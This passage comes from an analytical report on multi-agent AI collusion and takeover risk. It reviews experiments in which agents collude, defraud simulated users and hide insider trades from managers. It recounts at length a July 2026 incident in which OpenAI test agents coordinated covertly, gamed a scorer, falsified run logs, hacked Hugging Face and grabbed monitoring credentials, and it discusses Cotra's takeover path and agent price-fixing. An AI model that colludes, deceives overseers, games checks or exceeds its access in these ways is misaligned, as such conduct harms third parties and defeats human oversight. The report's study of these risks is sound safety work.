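Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed method in *COLOSSEUM*. They gave teams of agents cooperative jobs, such as dividing up software tasks, scheduling meetings, or moving patients and supplies between hospital departments. Each job had a known scoring rule. The agents discussed the job for several rounds and then acted. In some runs, two agents also had a private channel that the others could not read.

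The researchers measured collusion in two ways. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, read the agents' messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. A separate calculation ignored the messages and looked only at who did well out of the agents' choices. It uses an agent's regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same:

regret = best available reward − actual reward

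The coalition's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition's. A positive number means the coalition members came closer, on average, to their best available outcomes than the other agents did.

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, each choose a task. A and B share a private channel and persuade C and D to take unattractive tasks even though better ones are available.

| Agent | Best available reward | Actual reward | Regret |
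|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B (coalition) | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The coalition's average regret is 0.5 and the others' is 3, so the coalition's advantage is 2.5. This alone does not show that A and B colluded, because they may have been lucky or better suited to the good tasks. The researchers therefore ran the same job without the private channel and subtracted the advantage A and B had in that run. If that advantage was 1, the private channel added 1.5.

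The team's loss is a separate number. In the example, the agents together earned 29 points. If the best possible total was 36, the team lost 7 points, and its owner might notice the shortfall without knowing which agents caused it.

Using both measures is worthwhile because what agents say often differs from what they do. Agents may plan to collude and then fail to do it, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". They may also gain at their teammates' expense while their messages look innocent. A monitor that reads only messages would raise a false alarm in the first case and miss the second.

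### Agents with instructions to collude

Nakamura and colleagues told two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward. In 15 of the 19 models tested, the coalition's advantage was larger than in runs without a private channel. The judge's rating also rose by at least one point in 15 models. Most of these models can therefore collude when told to, at least in a small game where the researchers have chosen the accomplices.

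The agents were often bad at colluding. Pairs of Kimi-K2 agents, which run on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, planned to collude but passed over better tasks that were still available, even when they were allowed to choose first. Instructions that urged the agents to deceive and manipulate their teammates gave the coalition less of an advantage than the plain instruction did. In the software job, some attempts to persuade teammates raised the coalition's regret to as much as 2.77 times its usual level, because both colluders went for the same task.

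A colluder's position mattered as well as its skill. In the hospital job, one agent controlled the stock of shared supplies. Coalitions that included this agent could usually gain an advantage while the hospital system as a whole performed as well as it did with honest agents, so an owner who checked only the overall results would have seen nothing wrong. When told to cause damage, these coalitions raised the team's loss to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for honest teams, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result. Coalitions of ordinary department agents had fewer ways to do harm. An estimate of what a population could seize may therefore need to give more weight to a few colluders that control something everyone needs than to a larger number without that control.

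### Does colluding make agents more capable?

The clearest evidence comes from a fraud experiment in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The experiment simulated a social network with 10 fraudsters and 100 ordinary users, all of them AI agents. The users ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. Agents could post in public, send private messages and transfer pretend money, and the scenarios covered 28 kinds of fraud. The fraudsters all had instructions to defraud the users, but each could decide whether to work with the others.

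When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, they took money from 41 per cent of the users. When the researchers prevented them from cooperating, the same number of fraudsters took money from 17 per cent, and the share of private conversations that ended in fraud fell from 60.2 to 35 per cent. The cooperating agents divided up roles and advised one another on how to handle particular victims. Some posed as relatives or officials to make another agent's story believable.

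This experiment tests collective capability better than most because it changed only whether the agents could cooperate. However, it did not hold the amount of computing constant, and cooperating agents probably wrote more text. It also used only one model. Still, the increase from 17 to 41 victims is large, and an assessor who tested the fraudsters separately would have badly underestimated what they could do as a group.

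A larger population did not increase the effect further. In a simulation with 100 fraudsters and 1,000 users, agents running on another model, DeepSeek-V3, defrauded 7.4 per cent of the users after 50 steps, compared with 13 per cent in the smaller network. After 100 steps the figures were 16.5 and 18 per cent. The larger group had defrauded about nine times as many users by then, but it had ten times as many fraudsters and users.

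Shanghai AI Lab also concludes that more capable models collude more effectively. Its comparison of models gives some support to this:

| Model running the fraudsters | Users defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 17% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 11% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
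| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2% | 0% |

The weakest models hardly ever persuaded anyone in private. But comparing the models does not show that more capable ones gain more from colluding, because a more persuasive fraudster would also defraud more people when working alone, and only DeepSeek-R1 was tested with cooperation switched off. The link between capability and successful fraud also has large exceptions. OpenAI's o4-mini matched or beat DeepSeek-R1 on most of the general ability tests in the same report, yet defrauded only 6 per cent of the users.

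Willingness probably explains part of the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to take part when the harm was obvious. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in a larger share of its private conversations than DeepSeek-R1, but reached far fewer victims overall. The scores therefore reflect both ability and willingness. Small gaps between models mean little, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 11 per cent in this comparison but 13 to 18 per cent with the same number of agents in the test of population size.

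### Do agents collude without instructions?

*COLOSSEUM* tested for collusion by opening a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without changing any agent's instructions, which did not hint at collusion. The paper reports that the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but chance alone would produce a rise in about half of them if the channel made no difference.

Averaged over all the models, the advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. The judge's rating rose reliably, by 0.51 points on its scale of 0 to 5. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe the effect as mainly on communication. They found a larger advantage in 50 runs of GPT-4.1 mini, but they had picked that model because it stood out in the first round, and they treat the result as exploratory.

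Even the change in communication is hard to interpret. In one uninstructed private message, an agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner choose a different one to avoid duplication, which a helpful colleague might also do. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that from the effect of secrecy. It therefore provides little evidence that ordinary agents start plotting once they can talk privately.

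Larger models showed less of this uninstructed gain than smaller ones. This is consistent with the fraud experiment, where the researchers supplied the criminal goal, because a model can become better at collusion while becoming less inclined to it. An assessor therefore needs to measure both ability and inclination.

Onyame and colleagues found a much bigger effect when agents had a strong temptation to break the rules. In their simulation, AI agents managed a company's investments and received a secret tip from a colleague about a merger, which would be illegal to trade on. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others three agents shared it, with one gathering information, one recommending a strategy, and one making the trade and reporting to the manager. No prompt told the agents to use the tip, hide it or coordinate a lie, although one version of the instructions encouraged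 cheating and lying for profit in general.

The experiment covered seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure. Each combination was run 100 times with single agents and 100 times with teams, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs and 14,000 team runs.

| What happened | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Made the forbidden trade | 35.4% | 68.2% |
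| Hid the tip in the report, among runs with a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when asked, among runs with a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The bottom row is the product of the three above it. Nearly all of the difference between single agents and teams comes from the first row, because working in a team mainly made the trade itself more likely. Once they had made the trade, both almost always hid the reason.

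The gap between single agents and teams was widest when failure threatened the company's survival and could get the agents replaced. Under that pressure, single agents explicitly told to act ethically made the trade in 10 per cent of runs, and teams given the same instructions did so in 91 per cent. All seven models made the trade more often in teams, though the increase ranged from under 8 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B to more than 50 for Llama-3.3-70B.

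It is less clear that collusion explains these figures. The first agent's job was to pass on relevant information, including private tips, and the second's was to turn it into a recommendation. By the time the third agent decided, another agent might already have endorsed the trade. Splitting a decision among several people can weaken each person's sense of responsibility even when they don't conspire, and the same may be true of agents. The paper includes transcripts of real collusion. In one, a team running on Gemma-3-27B privately agreed to deny knowing about the merger, then gave the manager matching false accounts. But the paper does not count how often teams made such agreements.

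The comparison has other weaknesses. The judge counted any committed order for the company's shares as a forbidden trade, whether or not the tip had motivated it. The paper also prints a full scenario for the single agent but none for the team, so readers cannot check whether the two faced equally tempting situations. The increase is large and consistent enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it, but they make the exact figures somewhat less reliable.

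The result also depends on training. When the researchers trained the models to be honest, using examples unrelated to investment, the share of team runs that ended in sustained deception fell from 62 to 15 per cent. A measured rate of collusion therefore applies only to the version of the model tested, and an assessor would have to repeat the test after each round of training. The section on markets describes experiments on another kind of uninstructed coordination, price-fixing between agents that sell goods.

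### Shared habits and committed minorities

Agents can also come to act alike without any of them planning it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025) by having groups of 24 or more agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and had no information about the group as a whole.

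The groups of agents settled on a single name. They tended to favour some names over others, even when agents tested alone had shown no preference. The researchers then added a minority of agents that always used a different name. When the minority was large enough, the rest of the group switched to that name. The minority size needed differed between models and depended on which name the group was already using.

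A naming convention harms nobody, so this is evidence about coordination rather than collusion. But it suggests that someone who controls part of a population may be able to redirect the rest without persuading each agent separately. If the change comes suddenly once the minority reaches a critical size, people may have little warning.

Other experiments found a more gradual effect. In the meeting-scheduling job, Nakamura and colleagues had several hostile agents repeat the same false claim, for example that a colleague was away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars, but the final schedules suffered less than one might expect from this rise. When each liar made a claim about a different colleague, the schedules got worse, but fewer agents believed the claims. In networks where messages had only a short way to travel, agents could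 check a claim with their neighbours and reject it.

Repeating a lie may work differently from breaking a convention, because agents in the naming game lose points if they switch before the others do. An assessor would need to know which kind of influence a takeover would require. Magistrali and Shani could predict the effect of their saboteurs from the group's earlier behavior, so watching a population may give some warning.

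### What small simulated worlds leave out

The fraud victims were AI agents running an older model, and the experiment does not show whether real people would be easier or harder to fool. The simulated network also lacked many of the checks that slow real fraud, such as proof of identity and payment delays. Most of the models in these studies are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results may understate what current agents can do. Some agents may also have recognised that they were in a test and behaved differently. *COLOSSEUM* used realistic tasks to reduce this risk but did not measure it.

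The simulations also made collusion easier by bringing the colluders together. *COLOSSEUM* opened a channel between two agents, the fraudsters knew who their accomplices were, and the trading agents already belonged to one team. Agents in a large, mixed population would have to find willing partners without approaching an agent that might report them. None of the three studies rewarded agents for exposing a plot, which is the sort of safeguard Drexler's argument relies on. Most of the *COLOSSEUM* teams, and all of the fraud rings and trading teams, ran on copies of a single model. The experiments therefore provide considerable evidence about how copies work together, but almost none about the diverse, competing systems Drexler has in mind. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence from outside the laboratory, though it is a single case.

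Detecting collusion would also be harder in a real population. The *COLOSSEUM* score works only if the assessor already knows which agents might be colluding and can compare their results with everyone else's. A population of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 possible pairs. A test that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent pairs would produce about 25,000 false alarms, not counting any from groups of three or more.

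## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: 1,200 agents acting together

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another without help and used a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the laboratory tests of collusion, by contrast, researchers chose which agents would collude and gave them a way to communicate.

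Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's own technical report covers the security failures and the company's response in more detail.

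### From separate tests to a joint attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test to find out the most its models could do. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are accidentally impossible, because the flaw cannot lead to the flag.

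Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. But they all got software from one internal service, and agents in training had been leaving notes for one another there since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff, who traced the alarm to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy use by agents brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

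The company then launched tens of thousands of agents. Most of those that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

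Within hours the group had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they inferred that the scorer would also check the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent the following days trying to defeat this check, although OpenAI had not set one up.

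They tried replacing the test software with a version they could beat, falsifying the records of their runs, and interfering with the grading. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer operated. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of other agents dropped their projects to join in.

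That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems for the first time. OpenAI reports that less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

The attack weakened sharply at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the runs, but do not know which. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so this cannot have been a response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led to its investigation, and a day later it connected its agents to the attack.

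### What can be computed from the figures

The incident is the largest recorded case of agents coordinating without permission. The published numbers allow some calculations, but several of the denominators needed to calculate a rate of collusion are missing.

| Measure | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Launched agents that used the board | about 1,200 of "tens of thousands" | the exact number launched, which OpenAI withheld |
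| Board users that joined the attack | about 700 of 1,200, or 58% | how many were still running when it began |
| Established board users that joined | over 90% of 533 | how agents that never stayed on the board would have behaved |
| Messages and files per board user | over 70,000 ÷ 1,200, or about 58 | how unevenly the agents posted |

If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 6 per cent of them used the board, compared with 2 per cent if it launched 60,000. Neither figure would be a good estimate of the share of agents willing to collude, because agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help and may never have come across the board.

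The 58 per cent covers all 1,200 agents on the board, while the 90 per cent covers only the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack started. At least 480 of those 533 joined, which leaves about 220 attackers among the other 667, or one in three. Some of the 667 had probably stopped running before the attack began, so the 58 per cent is likely to understate how willing the agents were. The 90 per cent is likely to overstate it, because those agents had already chosen to stay on a board devoted largely to cheating, and some that joined the attack may have taken part only briefly.

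Both rates also depend heavily on the impossible tasks. Across many attempts, OpenAI found, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that set. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. An assessor who ran the same models on solvable tasks with short time limits might have seen almost no coordination and could have concluded the models were safe to run in large numbers.

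The two models may also have differed in how readily they joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators the records of runs that a simple search had linked to the board, 1,074 of them by the research model and 122 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues estimate that Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the attackers, or some 35 agents. If so, about 29 per cent of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 62 per cent of the others. The comparison is rough because the 5 per cent is an estimate and OpenAI may have launched the two models at different times with different budgets. Without the number of launches for each model, nobody outside the company can calculate which was more likely to find the board.

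The incident also provides a rare measurement of how quickly defenders respond. The board had been running for almost 11 days when OpenAI's alert came. Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after the first breach.

### How the agents divided the work

The board began as a place to ask questions. About ten hours after it opened, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent became the group's leading coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning that it should build a way to delegate work rather than own everything, and then sent hundreds of assignments.

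Its control was far from complete. While it was active, it sent about 10 per cent of assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent by 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, so its influence reached further than its own messages. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

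The attack on Hugging Face had other coordinators, including the agent that first ran commands on the company's systems. Most of the attackers do not seem to have been following orders at all. The investigators had AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
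| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A shared problem and a public announcement were enough to bring in most of the group. This matters for estimates of takeover capability because it suggests that a large group can redirect itself within hours even if no single agent has authority over it. Defenders would also gain less by targeting a leader. All 11 of the attack's most important coordinators stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply, but so many other agents stopped at the same time that the effect of losing the coordinators can't be isolated.

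OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Both readings are possible because nearly all the agents mentioned both motives, as the table shows. When the AI analysts picked one primary motive for each agent, they judged that about 60 per cent mainly wanted to learn about the scorer and 30 per cent wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. But the agents could already generate every flag, so a stolen answer key would have been little use to them.

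The agents also invented rules for working together. They used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to keep others from interfering with shared files, and they named owners for some of the files. In one case, a file's owner fell silent and the file disappeared. A teammate with a backup copy looked up how long the group had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file only when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, which was too little time for anyone to respond. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work.

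New conventions spread unevenly. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. The first mailbox never received a message, but other agents copied the second. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, nineteen agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. They signed only 429 messages, under 1 per cent of those on the board. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

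Anthropic had said that agents struggled to deal with one another as equals without a hierarchy. The July agents had many of those difficulties but still accomplished a lot.

### Risking their own tasks for the group

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, testing whether the replacement software would load meant disabling the original, which the agent could not then restore. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One recruiter argued that the volunteer had nothing to lose, because it had already spoiled its own chances, and that the experiment could "save hundreds" of others.

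As that argument shows, many of the sacrifices were small. Agents that had already seen the flag believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. An agent that puts its chance of passing at 2 per cent gives up little by sacrificing that chance to help hundreds of others. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

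Agents could be more careful when the risk to themselves was higher. One agent proposed a way to gather information about the scorer that carried some risk for whoever tried it, and several others adopted it as they neared the end of their budgets. When its own turn came, the agent that had proposed the method estimated that its version had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of spoiling its task and less than a 5 per cent chance of helping, so it removed it minutes before submitting.

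Still, agents regularly shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Several runs ended abruptly after dangerous experiments. This behavior counts against the argument that separate AIs will fail to cooperate because each will look after itself. Apart from a few explicit trades, the agents had no way to reward or punish one another, yet they contributed to a common project. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to improvised channels, where training then reinforced it.

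The agents didn't report one another either. Many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part for that reason. The group also dropped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset after one agent vetoed it as social engineering. But a search of about 1,300 runs found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Drexler's argument against collusion relies on the risk that one conspirator will expose the rest. That risk was close to zero in July, although the agents came from only two models from the same company, and nobody had offered them a way to report.

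### How much did coordination help?

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It built beatable versions of many of the test programs. It also developed tools that made the record of a run show a different command from the one the agent had actually run. At least 96 runs, about 7 per cent, contain such falsified entries. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

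The clearest case is the scorer, which started only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so no agent could observe it and then use what it saw. But agents could arrange for information to reach the others through the board after their own runs had ended. The group learned the beginning of the command that launched the scorer this way, and later agents designed their experiments around it. More time would not have helped an agent working alone, because its run had to end before the scorer started.

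The other milestones are weaker evidence. The investigators acknowledge that they would need further experiments to judge how difficult these were, and that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' goals rather than distracted from them. There was plenty of distraction, such as when agents confidently predicted when their computers would next reset and others changed their plans to fit predictions that turned out to be wrong.

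The group also failed at its main goal, finding no general way past the scorer during the period that the investigators studied. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives", which is compatible with this failure if OpenAI means the break-in, since the agents did gain deep access to Hugging Face. But the break-in was a means to an end, and what the agents found there did not help them trick the scorer, so a group can evidently do serious harm even when it fails at its main goal.

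The most expensive mistake was the belief in a scorer that read the records. An agent that ignored the board's advice and simply submitted the flag would have passed. Over a thousand agents failed to correct this error, partly because none of them could see its own mark, and perhaps also because copies of one model that read the same paper tend to draw the same conclusion from it. (The investigators did not examine in detail what the agents finally submitted, so some may have passed without knowing it.)

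To measure how much the board helped, OpenAI would have to repeat the tests with the agents kept apart, as Park and colleagues did with their puzzle games. Nobody has done this, and OpenAI has since locked the research model away. The incident therefore sets a minimum for what such a group could do, but it doesn't provide a multiplier for teamwork that an assessor could apply to another population.

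### Data, cost and limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment from the company, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They had 1.2 million entries from the board, which they reassembled into just over 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 records of individual runs, many of them millions of tokens long, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

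By the end of the inquiry, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their data or to a script that one had written. But for their first two visits, they had only about 285 runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Those runs covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered the falsified records only on the third visit, so a shorter inquiry would have missed one of the most important findings.

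The investigators could not read this much material themselves, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages of it. These AI analysts missed data, invented differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

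Even with this help, the work cost about $300 in computing per run. At that rate, examining a million agents would cost about $300 million. Anyone assessing a much larger population would have to rely on samples, which are good for estimating common behaviour but likely to miss a few agents that do something unusual.

The terms of the inquiry imposed other limits. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they could not test how it would behave under other conditions. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators state that these removals did not affect their conclusions except where they say so. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in different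 circumstances, which is the question that matters most for takeover.

### The German wiki

The July board was one of several places where OpenAI's agents had found one another. On 4 September four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reported that agents had taken over DSEWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. Willison (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, and a human moderator removed them on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed a moderator was deleting their pages, they made backup copies. The activity stopped on 22 June, except for a brief return in early July.

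These agents were working on web research tasks that seem to have had a time limit, and they left one another answers to save time. They also shared ways around the restrictions on their internet access. Reports about the wiki don't describe any long joint projects like those of July.

Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. Ars Technica's figures imply about five messages per name, compared with 58 per agent on the July board. But there may have been fewer than 3,700 agents, because one agent can use several names. The researchers who studied the wiki had to work from public pages, whereas in the July investigation Wijk and colleagues could match names to the records of individual runs.

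The researchers also had to infer who owned the agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune, and the activity stopped after the site received visits that the researchers linked to the company. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it, and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

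Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours of the report, an independent researcher in Germany was finding more places where agents had posted, with the help of his own AI agent. A later article in Fortune (2026) describes close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

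The figure of 1,200 covers only the users of one board, during one set of tests, over less than a week. Nobody knows how many OpenAI agents were communicating without permission in the summer of 2026. The known total rose whenever somebody searched a new place, and volunteers without access to OpenAI's records did much of the searching.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra was one of the three investigators and the source of the computing estimates that Karnofsky used. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that developers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those earlier cases, single agents had altered a test or looked up an answer. In July, over a thousand agents worked for days to undermine the scoring system, and those near the end of their runs handed projects on to others. She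 thought another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them.

Some readers understood her to mean that a takeover might be six months away. On 30 August she added an explanation of her reasoning. The six months referred to the first step only: by then, she expected, leading agents would probably be capable of establishing a rogue deployment inside an AI company. The later steps had no date. Parts of the path have a partial counterpart in what happened in July:

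| Step on Cotra's path | Closest counterpart in the incident |
|---|---|
| Agents establish a hidden deployment inside an AI company | Agents communicated for almost 11 days before the alert, but in runs that OpenAI itself had started |
| They compromise the systems meant to detect and remove them | On 19 July agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, on the same day that the tool raised the alarm |
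| They bring newer, more capable models into the group | Agents running on a different unreleased model reused material that earlier agents had left behind, and regained administrator access |
| The company hands over more and more of its work, including AI development, to the compromised systems | None |
| Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, and the group can seize hard power | None |

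The third row has received too little attention. The agents of 19 July had different training from those that attacked Hugging Face, and nobody had recruited them. They found useful material in a shared system and used it. A rogue group might therefore pass on its gains to later models without persuading them of anything, as long as it left useful material where they would look.

The last two steps depend on what people do. A company would have to give AI systems control over its operations without being able to verify their loyalty, and governments would have to rely on the results. Network tests and tabletop exercises more directly address whether control of a company could then become armed force. The point of no return on this path would probably come before the final step, when people at the company can no longer find out what their systems are doing. Governments might still be able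 to shut the company down then, if someone could tell them they needed to.

Cotra's percentage is hard to test because it measures distance along several dimensions, none of which has a unit. It is also not a probability. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. A group that had completed two would have about a 34 per cent chance of finishing. Cotra gave no figures for the individual steps. Her comparison is also based on a single jump over six months, which is weak evidence of how large the next one will be.

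Some critics doubt that the agents were pursuing anything like power. They think the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating, concealing things and breaking into computers helped them do it. The evidence supports this account, since the agents wanted to pass a test, tried to deceive an automated scorer, and very rarely thought about hiding from people. This is only partly reassuring, because they still acquired passwords, administrator rights and access to another company's systems, which would have been just as useful for a more ambitious goal. It is unknown whether agents like these could stay hidden from people looking for them, because they hardly tried. Cotra thinks they could easily have made the effort if they had been concerned about human investigators instead of the scorer.

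A more practical objection is that OpenAI's precautions were poor and better ones would prevent the first step. One reader asked why the company had not run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. OpenAI has since restricted those connections and extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It reports that this monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its commercial products also made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test.

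These measures would make a repeat of July much less likely. They are less convincing against Cotra's scenario, in which the agents are more capable and are trying to avoid the monitors. If 1 in 100 agents would otherwise break out, about 100 in a population of a million still would after a hundredfold reduction, and one agent was enough to start the July message board. Monitoring also depends on people acting on its warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had correctly traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board, but they let the run continue when they could have stopped it.

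## Markets run by AI agents: pricing cartels and economic control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got passwords and computers by breaking in. An AI population could also gain resources through ordinary business, since companies already let software set prices, order stock and choose suppliers. Agents could earn money and spend it on more computing power, or gradually take over decisions about how firms spend people's money.

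Economists have a good measure of how much a group of AI sellers takes from its customers. In a simulated market, a researcher can calculate what the sellers would earn if they competed and if they acted as a monopoly, then see where the agents' earnings fall between the two. This measure doesn't show who controls the money afterwards, and there is far less data on that.

### High prices without an agreement

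Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each of 300 periods, both agents chose a price without knowing the other's choice, which economists call Bertrand competition. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first seller sells this many units:

*q*₁ = 100 × *A*₁ ÷ (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 1), where *A*₁ = *e*^((2 − *p*₁) ÷ 0.25) and *A*₂ = *e*^((2 − *p*₂) ÷ 0.25)

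A lower price attracts customers from the rival. The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. If the sellers compete, each charges 1.47 and earns 22.29 per period, because at that price neither can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 on each.

The monopoly price is hard for two separate sellers to sustain. If both charge 1.92, either could raise its profit to about 41 by cutting its price to about 1.66, which would reduce the other's profit to about 20. High prices therefore tend to collapse unless each seller expects a cut to start a price war.

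The agents ran on GPT-4 and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the past 100 periods, and could leave notes for its next decision. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate or that their rival was an AI. They still quickly reached prices above the competitive level. When the instructions included a repeated reminder not to undermine profitability, profits came close to the monopoly level. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

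The standard collusion index puts such results on a common scale:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

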